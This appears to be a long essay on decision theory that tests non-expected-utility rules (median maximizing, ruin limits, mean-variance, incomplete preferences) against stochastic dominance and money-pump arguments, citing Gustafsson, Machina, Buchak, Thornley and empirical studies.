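Y beats X whenever Y shows a 4, which happens with probability 2/3. X beats Z whenever Z shows a 2, also with probability 2/3. But Z beats Y with probability 5/9, because a 5 always wins and a 2 wins if Y shows a 1. Someone who always prefers the die more likely to win therefore prefers Y to X, X to Z and Z to Y, and no assignment of utilities to the dice can represent these preferences.

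The circle arises only when each option serves as the target for the next, so it disappears if she faces an opponent who has already chosen a die. Against an opponent holding Y, she wins with probability 1/3 if she rolls X and 5/9 if she rolls Z, so she should roll Z. The opponent's roll is an independent random target, and maximizing the chance of beating it is expected-utility maximization.

Samuelson aimed the charge of intransitivity at Kelly betting because its defenders stress that the Kelly bettor will probably end up ahead. Thorp replied that the defenders rely on *almost certainly* ending up ahead, and that this relation is transitive. If A almost surely exceeds B and B almost surely exceeds C, then A almost surely exceeds C. He proved an approximate version for a finite number of bets. Suppose A beats B with probability 1 − ε₁ and B beats C with probability 1 − ε₂. A can fail to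 beat C only if A fails to beat B or B fails to beat C, so A beats C with probability at least 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂).

This answer works well for short chains of comparisons at high probabilities. If A beats B with 94% probability and B beats C with 94% probability, then A beats C with at least 88% probability. But the chances of losing add up over longer chains. For example, suppose twenty options pay amounts that depend on a draw from twenty numbered tickets. The first option pays $1 on ticket 1, $2 on ticket 2, and so on up to $20. Each later option pays $1 more than the one before it on every ticket, except that it pays $1 where the previous option pays $20. Each option then beats the one before it with 95% probability, but the first also beats the twentieth with 95% probability.

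The twenty options are also all the same lottery, since each gives an equal chance of every whole sum from $1 to $20. If we take a cent off every prize in the second option, it still beats the first with 95% probability, although the first now stochastically dominates it. So a person who looks only at how often one option beats another, ignoring the size of the difference, can choose a worse lottery even if she insists on near-certainty.

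Kelly betting is itself transitive, because the Kelly bettor ranks her stakes by expected log growth, and a ranking by a single number can't be circular. Thorp also points out that a portfolio with the highest expected log wealth is never stochastically dominated. Samuelson's charge does weaken the attempt to justify the rule, over a finite number of bets, solely on the grounds that its user will probably be ahead.

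### The highest median

A person who wants a good typical result may choose the option with the highest median. Charles Manski proposed a general version of this rule in 1988, in which the agent maximizes some fixed quantile of her results. An agent who maximizes the 10th percentile is cautious, and one who maximizes the 90th is bold. Manski and Mullahy explain in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) that such an agent only has to rank outcomes from worst to best, without saying how much better one is than another. They add that clinical trials that compare treatments by median survival time use essentially this rule.

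Suppose someone who ranks gambles by their median payoff can have $5 for sure or a 60% chance of $10. The gamble has a median of $10, so she takes it. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that she gets nothing whichever option she chooses. The gamble becomes a 36% chance of $10, with a median of zero, and the sure $5 becomes a 60% chance of $5, with a median of $5, so she now prefers the second option. Mixing both options with the same third lottery has reversed her preference, which violates independence. She also violates continuity. Any chance of $10 above one half is as good to her as $10, and any chance below one half is as good as nothing, so no chance of $10 is exactly as good as $5.

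The reversal need not trouble her, because she wants the largest sum she has at least an even chance of getting, and in each choice she takes the option that offers it. A critic can object, as Demski does, that this is an odd goal, but she still pursues it effectively.

Her indifference is harder to defend. A 60% chance of $10 has the same median as a certain $10, so she wouldn't pay a cent to exchange the gamble for the certain sum. Manski and Mullahy note that quantile maximizers never prefer a stochastically dominated option, but can be indifferent between it and the option that dominates it. Manski's remedy was to compare further quantiles in a fixed order whenever the first is tied. If she looks at the 25th percentile next, it is zero for the gamble and $10 for the certain sum, so she prefers the certain sum. A dominating lottery has no lower quantiles and at least one higher one, so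 with a full enough list of quantiles she will always prefer it. She still violates independence and continuity, since the tie-breaks don't affect the choices above.

### A limit on the chance of ruin

Many investors want the highest average return they can get while keeping the chance of ruin below a fixed limit. Suppose an entrepreneur's limit is 5%. She can take $100,000 for sure or start a venture that pays $120,000 on average but has a 6% chance of ruining her. She takes the $100,000 because the venture exceeds her limit. Then someone offers to flip a fair coin to decide between the two. The flip has only a 3% chance of ruining her and pays $110,000 on average, so she prefers it to the sure $100,000.

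By independence, if she prefers the safe option to the venture, she should also prefer it to a coin flip between them. Instead, she would most like a biased coin that picks the venture five times in six, because this brings her chance of ruin up to exactly the 5% limit. Continuity fails too. It requires some mixture of the two options to be exactly as good to her as $99,000, but every mixture is either at least as good as $100,000 or over the limit. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, attributes both failures to the fact that no increase in average wealth can make up for even a slight breach of the limit. He credits the economist Karl Borch with observing that no utility function can represent such preferences.

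Arzac suggests a close substitute that does have a utility function. The investor counts her final wealth at face value if it is above the survival level and subtracts a fixed penalty if it is below. Her expected utility is her average wealth minus the penalty times her chance of ruin. If the penalty is below about $333,000, the entrepreneur accepts the venture and also prefers the coin flip to the safe option. If it is larger, she rejects both.

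A limit on the chance of ruin and a penalty for ruin can lead to different choices even when the investor can't choose by coin flip. In Arzac's example, three portfolios have chances of ruin of 35%, 55% and 75%, with average wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. An investor with a limit of 60% chooses the middle one. But a coin flip between the other two would have the same 55% chance of ruin and a higher average, about 1.0, so no size of penalty makes the middle portfolio best. Arzac concludes that an investor who accepts expected utility theory should not use a fixed limit.

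For an investor who doesn't accept the theory, whether a strict limit makes sense depends on its purpose. Arzac observes that even advocates of the method admit that the right limit may depend on how much average wealth is at stake. If she picked 5% as a round number and would accept 5.1% for a fortune, she has misdescribed what she wants, and a penalty would describe it better. But if, for instance, her lender will call in its loan when her chance of ruin passes 5%, she has good reason to treat 4.9% and 5.1% very differently. Her rule also respects stochastic dominance. A dominating option never has a higher chance of ruin and always has a higher average, so she will never choose the option it dominates. However, her rule gives no guidance when every option breaches the limit.

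### Mean minus a multiple of variance

The best-known way to balance return against risk is Markowitz's. An investor considers only the mean and variance of her return, and prefers a higher mean and a lower variance. She might compare portfolios by subtracting a fixed multiple of each one's variance from its mean.

Suppose she subtracts 0.02 times the variance from the mean, and a stranger offers her a free 10% chance of winning $100. The mean is 10 and the variance is 900, so the offer scores 10 − 18, or −8. Doing nothing scores zero, so she turns it down. With this multiple, she refuses any free chance of $100 below 50%. Yet she would accept $100 for sure, which scores 100. Since her preference between $100 and nothing reverses when we mix each with a 90% chance of nothing, she violates independence. Refusing the offer is also much worse than just violating independence, because a free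 chance of winning money stochastically dominates no chance at all.

The trouble with variance as a measure of risk is that unexpectedly high payoffs increase it too. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) illustrates this with a puzzle from Borch. One ticket pays 25 or −5 and another pays 45 or −5, with equal chances in each case. The second is plainly better, but the tickets have means of 10 and 20 and variances of 225 and 625, so someone who subtracts 0.025 times the variance from the mean is indifferent between them. Borch showed how to construct such a pair for any two different combinations of mean and variance that an investor considers equally good. He told his students that the mean-variance method "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice". Thorp gives a more extreme example, in which one security pays between 1 and 3 and another between 10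 and 100, with all amounts in each range equally likely. Markowitz's theory doesn't rank them, because the second has both a higher mean and a higher variance. An investor who subtracts a tenth of the variance from the mean would choose the first.

Johnstone and Lindley think Borch went too far, since mean and variance are enough in some settings. A person with the quadratic utility function 2ax − x² has an expected utility of 2aμ − (μ² + σ²), which depends only on the mean μ and the variance σ². But more money makes her worse off once she has more than a, so her choices are sensible only if no option can pay more than that. If returns follow a normal distribution, an investor with utility 1 − e^(−κx) ranks them by exactly μ − κσ²/2. This is a good guide for the many portfolios whose returns are close enough to normal, but not for lottery tickets or, in general, for a coin flip between two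 portfolios with normal returns.

Hakobyan and Lototsky's rule for choosing a stake has the same flaw if someone uses it for anything else. A person who subtracts half the variance of growth from expected growth would decline a free 10% chance of multiplying their wealth by 100, because it adds 0.46 to expected growth while half the variance is 0.95. The rule works well for a single favourable coin because a larger stake there always raises both the possible loss and the possible gain.

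### Which failures damage the goal

In every case above, the person prefers more money to less, at least up to some point, so we can test each rule by checking whether it ever leads her to prefer a stochastically dominated option.

| What she maximizes or follows | Axioms that fail | Can she prefer a dominated option? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching an independent target | None | No |
| Half-Kelly stakes | At least one, but the stakes don't settle which | Yes, when a win is certain |
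| Chance of beating the alternative | Transitivity | Yes |
| Median | Independence and continuity | No, though she may be indifferent |
| Mean, within a limit on ruin | Independence and continuity | No |
| Mean minus a multiple of variance | Independence | Yes |

The mean-variance investor should stop applying her rule to free tickets, and anyone who wants money rather than victories should stop choosing options by how often one beats another. Both can keep the concerns that led them to these rules, such as a dislike of large losses. The half-Kelly gambler needs a smaller correction. She can keep her current stakes when her edge is small, as it is in most real betting, and raise them when a win is nearly certain.

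A rule can pass the test and still serve its user badly. A median maximizer, for example, may accept a 49% chance of disaster. But someone who actually cares about the median, or who faces a fixed limit on her risk of ruin, gets what she wants from each choice. If violating independence harms her, the harm must come from how her choices combine, as when the entrepreneur's coin lands on the venture and she has to refuse it to stay within her own limit.

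## Whether incoherent choices defeat the agent's own goal

Money-pump arguments are meant to prove that anyone whose preferences break the axioms can lose out over a series of trades, even though she finds each trade acceptable when she makes it.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the money-pump argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. In the version that opens Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a university has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000 a year, and the alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up brings more prestige for slightly less money. But he prefers assistant to full, because an extra $1,000 is a lot. For $20, the dean lets him swap the full professorship for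 the assistant one. For another $20 he can swap that for the associate one, and for a third $20 he can have the full professorship back. He ends up with the contract he started with, $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

### The premises

To conclude that the professor's preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs premises of four kinds:

- The preferences: they go in a circle, and the professor would pay at least a little for whatever he prefers.
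- The trades: such a series is possible, and he knows all of it in advance. At each point he considers only what he can still get, and he predicts his own later choices.
- The loss: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- The generalization: if some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to do something irrational, those preferences are irrational even in someone who never meets that situation.

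He has to know the series in advance because a dean with secret information could profit from anyone, however rational.

The generalization is the boldest premise. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck, and he says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. Someone who judges a rule by how well it serves a goal can resist this premise, because a rule that fails only against an exploiter its user will never meet may still serve her goal well.

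### Seeing the whole series in advance

The dean's original scheme doesn't work on a professor who thinks ahead. Suppose he knows there will be three offers. If he held the associate contract at the third offer, he would swap it for the full professorship. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him a full professor who is $60 poorer. He would refuse it, because he would rather keep the assistant professorship he would hold by then. So he makes only the first swap, paying $20 for a contract he prefers to his original one, and nobody has exploited him.

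Gustafsson's improved scheme turns this foresight against him. The professor again starts with the full professorship. The dean makes up to three offers, and stops as soon as the professor accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

The professor would accept the third offer if he reached it, so refusing the second would make him an assistant professor. He would therefore accept the second, which means that refusing the first would make him an associate professor. He would rather be a full professor, even at a cost of $20, so he pays. Yet he could have kept the same contract for free by refusing all three offers. If a small change in money never alters his preferences, a longer series of such offers can make him pay more than a million dollars.

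Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible given the professor's preferences, since the professor can't trust himself to refuse the later offers. He blames the preferences, because only they keep the professor from getting a contract for free. This seems right for cyclic preferences. The professor wants some balance of money and prestige, but no contract is best by his own standards, so he can't say which result would count as success.

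### The ruin limit in stages

The entrepreneur with a 5% limit on her chance of ruin is in a better position because she has an exact goal, which is the highest average payoff within that limit. Her options were $100,000 for sure, a venture averaging $120,000 with a 6% chance of ruin, and a fair coin flip between the two.

Suppose she holds the sure $100,000, and a broker charges $1,000 to exchange it for the coin flip. Assume the fees don't affect her chance of ruin. She accepts because the flip still averages $109,000 after the fee, and its 3% chance of ruin is within her limit. If the coin lands heads, she gets the venture, which has a 6% chance of ruin. The broker then offers to exchange the venture for the original $100,000, for another $1,000 fee. She accepts because the venture's risk exceeds her limit. She ends with $98,000 after heads and $99,000 after tails, when she could have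 kept $100,000 either way.

The second fee could have been much larger, since after heads she would trade the venture for any sure sum that kept her solvent.

She went wrong by making each choice afresh, as if it were her last. She could instead predict her later choices, or she could adopt a plan and carry it out even if she would choose differently when looking at the later choice by itself. This last method is called resolute choice, and the philosopher Edward McClennen defended it in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). With the broker's two offers, the three methods lead to these results:

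| How she chooses | After heads | After tails | Overall average | Chance of ruin at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh each time | $98,000 | $99,000 | $98,500 | 0% |
| Predicting her later choices | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0% |
| Keeping to her plan | The venture, less $1,000 | $99,000 | $109,000 | 3% |

If she predicts her choices, she sees that she would give up the venture after heads, so she never buys the coin flip. She pays no fees, but she also can't get the option she likes best. Gustafsson wouldn't count this missed opportunity against her. He points out that an endless series of offers can make even an expected-utility maximizer miss a sure gain. For example, an exploiter might keep offering more money, on the condition that anyone who never stops accepting must give it all back and pay a penalty. Whenever the maximizer stops, she could have gained more by stopping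 later.

But a different series of offers makes her pay for what she already has. Suppose she starts with the coin flip and knows that after heads the broker will offer to swap the venture for $100,000, free of charge. Before the toss, he offers not to propose the swap if she pays him $9,000. If she refuses, she will take the swap after heads, so she will have $100,000 either way. If she pays, she has a flip that averages $101,000 with a 3% chance of ruin, so she pays. But she could have kept both the same flip and the $9,000 by refusing both offers. This is Gustafsson's money pump for independence, applied to her limit.

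It also applies to more ordinary caution. In another of his examples, someone prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose she holds the one-in-three chance and two draws will settle it, with a two-in-three chance of getting through the first and then an even chance of winning the second. If she gets through the first, she will want to swap her even chance for a sure million. She can predict this now and doesn't want it to happen, so she would pay to prevent the offer. A longer series has the same effect on people who give the usual answers to Allais's choices.

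Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, raises this kind of objection to risk-weighted utility, a theory that permits the Allais answers. The sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, tells an agent to ignore any state of the world in which her options have the same result. Briggs argues that agents who violate it can end up with a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have had a better outcome in every state. Buchak, who proposed the theory, had claimed that either prediction or resolute choice could keep such agents rational over time. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she explains that Briggs denies this of prediction. She still holds that these agents are rational over time, but accepts that the criticisms bring out some costs of her theory. The entrepreneur's $9,000 fee supports Briggs on this point, because prediction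 protects her from the first broker but is also the reason she pays the second.

### Keeping to the plan

A resolute entrepreneur keeps the venture after heads, and neither broker gets anything for his second offer or his promise to stay away. More generally, suppose an agent compares all the available plans at the start by the lottery each one leads to, using a rule that respects stochastic dominance. If she then carries out the plan she ranks highest, no other available plan can dominate it, so she will never pay for something that another plan would have given her free. The entrepreneur's rule respects dominance, so resolute choice protects her completely. The professor can also avoid the fee by resolving to refuse every offer, but he will still prefer another contract to the one he keeps.

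Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice is irrational. After heads, the entrepreneur prefers $100,000 to the venture, so keeping the venture means acting against her own preference. The plan looked good at the start because the alternative was $100,000 on both heads and tails, but that comparison no longer applies once the coin has landed. She might change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she prefers the venture after heads. But if she has to give up her original preferences to escape the pump, Gustafsson says, the argument against them has succeeded. She might also come to care about sticking to her plan for its own sake, but he replies that merely having made a decision gives her no reason to stand by it.

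The economist Mark Machina rejected the starting point of this criticism in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). The critic applies the agent's preferences among whole risks to what remains after heads, as if tails had never been possible. Machina argued that this begs the question against someone who violates independence, because she cares about how the parts of a risk fit together. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than simply give it to either child. After the toss, the loser asks for another toss. If she forgot the first toss, she would have the same reason to toss again as before, but she tells him that he has had his chance. She isn't tempted to toss again, because she wanted both children to have a chance and they have had one.

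Scott Garrabrant makes a similar case in his 2022 *Geometric Rationality* posts on LessWrong. He considers agents whose parts want different things, and in one of his models, the agent ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of the parts' expected utilities. Suppose one member of a couple wants to move to Boston and the other wants to move to Atlanta, and each has a utility of 1 for their preferred city and 0 for the other. Moving to either city for certain scores √(1 × 0) = 0, while a fair coin toss between them scores √(½ × ½) = ½. The couple is indifferent between the cities but prefers the toss to both, which violates independence. If they started afresh after each toss, they would always want another, and someone could charge them for every toss. If they keep to their original agreement, they toss once, move, and lose nothing.

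The mother and the couple have good reason to consider the branch that didn't happen, since fairness depends on who had a chance. It is less obvious that the entrepreneur does, because if she goes bankrupt after heads, it won't help her that tails would have been safe.

Whether she should keep the venture depends on what her limit is for. If a lender imposes it and checks her finances every month, the coin flip has an even chance of putting her in a situation she can't allow. She should then have turned the flip down at the start instead of relying on the 3% figure. Suppose instead that she manages a fund that backs hundreds of such businesses, and wants no more than 5% of them to fail. The limit then applies to her whole plan. If she flips a coin for each business and keeps the venture after heads, about 3% will fail, so she meets the limit by keeping to the plan. Swapping the ventures away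 would only lower her returns.

Resoluteness can also require an entrepreneur to face a frightening risk. A plan with a one-in-ten chance of leading to an even chance of ruin is within her limit, because the overall chance of ruin is 5%. But if the first draw goes badly, a resolute entrepreneur has to go ahead and face the even chance.

Resolute agents who violate independence also face a practical disadvantage. An expected-utility maximizer who reaches the venture needs to know only what may happen next, but a resolute agent who violates independence must also remember what would have happened on the branches she has left and decide how far back the plan began. Briggs raises the related problem that the agent loses a valuable way of simplifying a decision, because its parts have no stable value of their own. Buchak thinks that such agents can still simplify their decisions in natural ways,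 and points out that a practical disadvantage does not prove irrationality.

### Exploitation as a symptom

Many defenders of money-pump arguments would say that the focus on brokers misses the point. The philosopher David Lewis said the same about Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent. In a passage that Levy quotes, Lewis remarks that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can refuse to do business with them. He thinks that a person who is open to a Dutch book is irrational because she has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction", and that the possible loss is only a sign of this contradiction.

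In 2013, Gustafsson offered a version of the argument against cyclic preferences that needs no exploiter. If the professor has to choose once from all three contracts, he will prefer some other contract to whichever one he picks. Levy replies that this assumes the professor's preferences between pairs settle his preferences among all three. They needn't, as Broome's example of Maurice illustrates. Maurice can happily choose Rome when home and the mountains are both available, because choosing Rome over the mountains looks cultured and not cowardly. Levy adds that a person with cyclic preferences can also choose in some other way, such as at random. He concludes that neither version of the money pump proves that cyclic preferences are defective.

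This is a good defence of Maurice, but not of the professor. Maurice's options change in a way he cares about when the alternatives change. But a salary of $5,500 and the rank of associate professor are worth the same to the professor whatever the other offers are. If he treats the three-way choice differently from the pairwise choices, he needs a reason, and his concern for money and prestige doesn't give him one.

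Lewis's diagnosis also doesn't carry over easily to independence. The entrepreneur accepts the venture before the coin flip, when she would undertake it only on heads, and rejects it after heads. She holds two opinions about the same transaction only if what could have happened after tails makes no difference to the venture's value, and assuming that is very close to assuming independence. Machina would say that she has one opinion about a 3% risk and another about a 6% risk. So her critic can't appeal to a hidden contradiction and has to show that she loses by the standard of her own goal. If her limit applies to whole plans, she avoids that loss by keeping to the plan.

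### Losses outside thought experiments

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence that incoherent people lose money in practice. Among 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive choice, they found no demonstration of anyone being continually exploited through a cycle of three or more options.

They also reviewed 1,036 articles from a search on preference reversals. In a typical reversal, someone chooses lottery A over lottery B, but then asks $3 to sell A and $5 to sell B. A trader can sell her B for $5, let her swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, which leaves her $2 worse off. Only four of the studies tested whether people lost money this way, and in all four the reversals or the losses shrank with experience. In one, the share of reversals halved from 33% after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5% after the ninth. In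 another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In a third, they disappeared after three rounds in all but 2 of 54 participants. In the fourth, the average cost of a reversal fell by 39%, but reversals, which were already rare, didn't become less frequent.

The three researchers then asked the roughly 1,000 members of a mailing list on judgment and decision making for examples of incoherence that made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one, a study of betting, worth a closer look. The study found inconsistent bets, but the bets were hypothetical, and it didn't test whether the inconsistency would persist if someone exploited it.

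Arkes and colleagues add that the lack of evidence for harm doesn't show that incoherence is harmless. Most researchers never looked for harm, and those who looked and found none may have had trouble publishing. The four studies can also support the other side. People who saw what they were losing through their reversals mostly stopped, which suggests they regarded the reversals as mistakes. That is some evidence that this kind of incoherence serves nobody's goal, even if it rarely causes large losses for long. We can infer little from it about someone like the entrepreneur, who has a reason for her rule and would want to keep it.

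Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, report that incoherent people can even do better. They gave 881 people in Canada 72 choices, 40 between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later and 32 involving risk. The choices of the 553 people they classified as violating expected utility were worth $112 more in total than other people's. The highest and lowest totals were $1,159 apart. The difference fell to $56 after controlling for how much risk people took. People whose patience changed with the date of the first payment were ahead by $213.

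These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They are the average values of the options people chose, with later payments discounted at 5% a year, rather than actual winnings. Anyone who knowingly gives up some average return for safety gets a lower score, even if she gets just what she wants. Berg and colleagues note that most of the consistent people were consistently impatient or consistently cautious. So the study shows that people can be coherent and still make little money, but not that incoherence helps people reach their goals.

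The test for violations is also too strict. The researchers counted 422 people as violators because of a single pair of choices. Both choices offered a sure $60, against an even chance of $120 or nothing in one and an even chance of $80 or $40 in the other. These people took the gamble in one case and the sure sum in the other. Someone who is risk-averse at every level of money, or risk-seeking at every level, would not choose this way, but other expected-utility maximizers could. For example, if $0, $40, $60, $80 and $120 have utilities of 0, 50, 60, 75 and 90, the sure $60 beats the first gamble by 60 to 45 and loses to the second by 62.5 to 60. Many of the supposed violators may therefore have been maximizing expected utility.

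There is some evidence that inconsistent preferences have consequences outside the laboratory. In *Inconsistent Retirement Timing*, an online survey of more than 2,000 people, Merkle, Schreiber and Weber found that people with inconsistent time preferences retired 1.75 years earlier on average than consistent people. Among those still working, the planned retirement age fell as people got older, about twice as fast in the inconsistent group. This looks like the entrepreneur's problem, since people make a plan and drop it when the time comes. Whether retiring early is a loss depends on which preferences we judge it by. Someone who planned to retire at 65 but retires at 63 has failed by the standard of her plan, but she may be very glad she retired early.

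Incoherent beliefs may not be harmful either. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They found no correlation between the consistency of a person's probability estimates and their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Still, a person whose estimates contradict each other must have at least one of them wrong.

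Animals provide the most striking case of apparent incoherence that serves a goal. Arkes and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer of an animal trying to survive the winter. It can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one unit in each period, and dies if it runs out. In each period it chooses between two of three feeding places:

| Place | Chance of finding 2 units | Average net gain | Chance that a predator kills it |
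|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 55% | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 |

When the animal has between 15 and 38 units, its best choices are B over A, C over B, and A over C. Arkes and colleagues conclude that transitivity can't be a universal standard of rational behavior, because an animal that obeyed it would be less likely to survive.

The choices form a circle because each comparison assumes that the same two places will be available in every later period. If C is available, the animal can stay at A, where there are no predators, and go to C when its reserves run low, because C restores them quickly. If its only alternative to A is B, where reserves build up slowly, it has to go there much earlier. So choosing A today when C will be available tomorrow is a different option from choosing A today when only B will be. Throughout, the animal is maximizing its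 chance of survival, which is an expected utility with 1 for survival and 0 for death. Nobody could pump it with one-off swaps between the three places, because once we fix what will be available later, each place gives the animal a single chance of survival, and these three numbers can't form a circle.

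## Goals that leave some options unranked

Unlike the professor and the entrepreneur, many people can't always tell which of two options they prefer. Suppose a graduate who wants a worthwhile career has offers from a law firm and an orchestra. After long thought, she neither prefers one offer to the other nor finds them equally good, so her preferences violate completeness. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

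### Telling a gap from a tie

If the graduate were indifferent between law and music, any improvement to one offer would make her prefer that offer, just as someone who is indifferent between two $10 bills will take whichever comes with an extra cent. Suppose the law firm adds a $100 signing bonus. She prefers law with the bonus to law without it, but she still doesn't prefer law with the bonus to music. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test, and they call a lack of preference that remains after such an improvement a preferential gap. If we gave equal utilities to options between which she has no preference, both law offers would have the same utility as music, and therefore the same utility as each other, although she prefers the one with the bonus.

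A single choice is too little evidence of a preference, although economists who equate preference with choice might reply that she will pick one offer in the end. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley (2025) counts someone as lacking a preference between two options if she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. In his example, a customer picks unpredictably between pistachio and mint ice cream on Monday, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips on Tuesday. On Wednesday, when the pistachio has run out, he always takes the mint with chips over the plain mint. Together, these three patterns reveal a gap in his preferences. A survey that makes people name a favourite from each pair will miss such gaps, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds this flaw in much of the data that statisticians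 collect.

When two options are unranked, making one of them sufficiently better or worse usually produces a preference. Thornley's customer would prefer the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint, and a large enough bonus might lead the graduate to prefer law.

The test assumes that the graduate's preferences are transitive. In a second version of Gustafsson's coffee example, the drinker cares only about taste, so she is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. Her answers have the same pattern as the graduate's, but the cause is intransitive indifference, not a gap in her preferences. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly when such cases reveal incompleteness. They suggest that the cases threaten the possibility of rational choice only if the person's preferences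 are complete. The graduate can easily tell law from music, so a gap is the more natural reading of her answers.

### Ranking by several utility functions

No single utility function fits the graduate, but a set of them can. Suppose she has two ways of weighing up a career, one that stresses security and one that stresses self-expression:

| | Security | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 60 | 40 |
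| Law with $100 bonus | 60.1 | 40.1 |
| Music | 40 | 60 |

She prefers one option to another if both functions give it a higher expected utility. The bonus therefore improves the law offer without making it better than music. A bonus that added 25 to both of law's scores would make law the better offer.

She may choose any option that no available alternative beats, a rule known as maximality. From the three options in the table, she may choose either music or law with the bonus, but not law without it.

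The rule applies to lotteries too. Suppose she could also work as a lawyer for a record company, which scores 45 on both functions. She prefers neither law nor music to this compromise. But a coin toss between law and music has an expected score of 50 on both functions, so she prefers the toss to the compromise. She still satisfies independence, because each function ranks lotteries by expected utility, and completeness is the only expected-utility axiom she violates. Two functions aren't always enough, and *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* uses a family that can be uncountably large.

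### The pump against completeness

Suppose the graduate holds the law offer with the bonus. A recruiter lets her swap it for music, and then swap music for the law offer without the bonus. She can't rank music against either law offer, so maximality permits each swap when she considers it by itself. If she makes both, she ends up with the law offer without the bonus when she could have kept the one with it.

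Unlike the professor, whose preferences are circular, she doesn't have to make these trades. She can stop at B, and then the recruiter has only exchanged one career for another. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and agrees that it is a poor way to exploit anyone.

Thornley defends a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down, which prevents the loss. When the graduate swaps A for B, she turns down A. Since A-minus is worse than A, she then refuses to swap B for A-minus and keeps B.

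Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A-minus to B. The same holds in longer series of offers, provided that her preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can predict her own choices. Suppose the policy rules out some option X because she has turned down a better one, A. She then takes another option, C, that isn't worse than anything she has turned down. If she preferred X to C, she would also prefer A to C, so C would be worse than something she has turned down, which is a contradiction. An option like C is always available, because if everything ahead had been worse than what she was giving up, she would have foreseen this and not gone on.

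This is a form of resolute choice, but it is less demanding for the graduate than it was for the entrepreneur, who had to keep a venture when she would have preferred $100,000. The graduate only has to refuse a swap she had no particular wish to make.

Looking back isn't always enough. Suppose she holds law without the bonus, and the recruiter will let her swap it for music and then music for law *with* the bonus. If she only swaps for something she prefers, she will refuse the first swap and miss the bonus. She needs to compare whole plans at the start and avoid any that another plan beats. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a 2023 post by Sami Petersen, replies to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that preferential gaps lead agents into dominated strategies. Petersen proves that an agent can keep its gaps and still never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. At each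 point, the agent considers the plans it currently finds acceptable and picks one that none of the others beat at an earlier point. The proof also covers agents that are uncertain what will happen.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson thinks the graduate's mistake is the first swap, because she gives up A there. Once she has B, A is no longer available, and he thinks only the options still open to her should guide her choice. On this view, she can't rely on herself to refuse A-minus, so she should be cautious and keep A. He then constructs a pump that exploits this caution.

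Suppose she starts with the law offer and a $200 bonus. The recruiter proposes up to four swaps, and stops as soon as she accepts one:

1. Law with a $100 bonus.
2. Law with no bonus.
3. Music with a $100 bonus.
4. Music with no bonus.

If she ignores what she has turned down, she might accept the fourth swap, because she can't rank music with no bonus against law with $200. Refusing the third swap could therefore leave her with music and no bonus, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the music with $100 it offers. So if she gets that far, she will cautiously accept the third. But she can't rank music with $100 against law with no bonus, so she might accept the second swap, which offers law with no bonus. Refusing the first swap could therefore leave her with law and no bonus, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the law with $100 it offers. She therefore accepts the first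 swap and ends up with $100 less than if she had refused all four.

Thornley's policy protects her here too. Once she has refused law or music with $100, she won't accept the same option with nothing. If she refuses the first swap, she will therefore end up with either law and $200 or music and $100. Neither is worse than law with $100, so she has no reason to make that swap.

The disagreement is thus about whether her past choices may count. Gustafsson concedes that his argument would fail if it were irrational for her to depart from a tie-breaking rule she had adopted, but he thinks such a rule can't bind her. His position is hard to accept in this case, because her preferences don't settle the choice between B and A-minus and she has to settle it in some other way. If she may toss a coin, it is hard to see why she may not go by her past choices, which also saves her money.

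### What the theorems assume

Many writers had treated it as proven that anyone whose choices don't fit expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. In his 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley went through the theorems they cited and argued that none of them establishes this.

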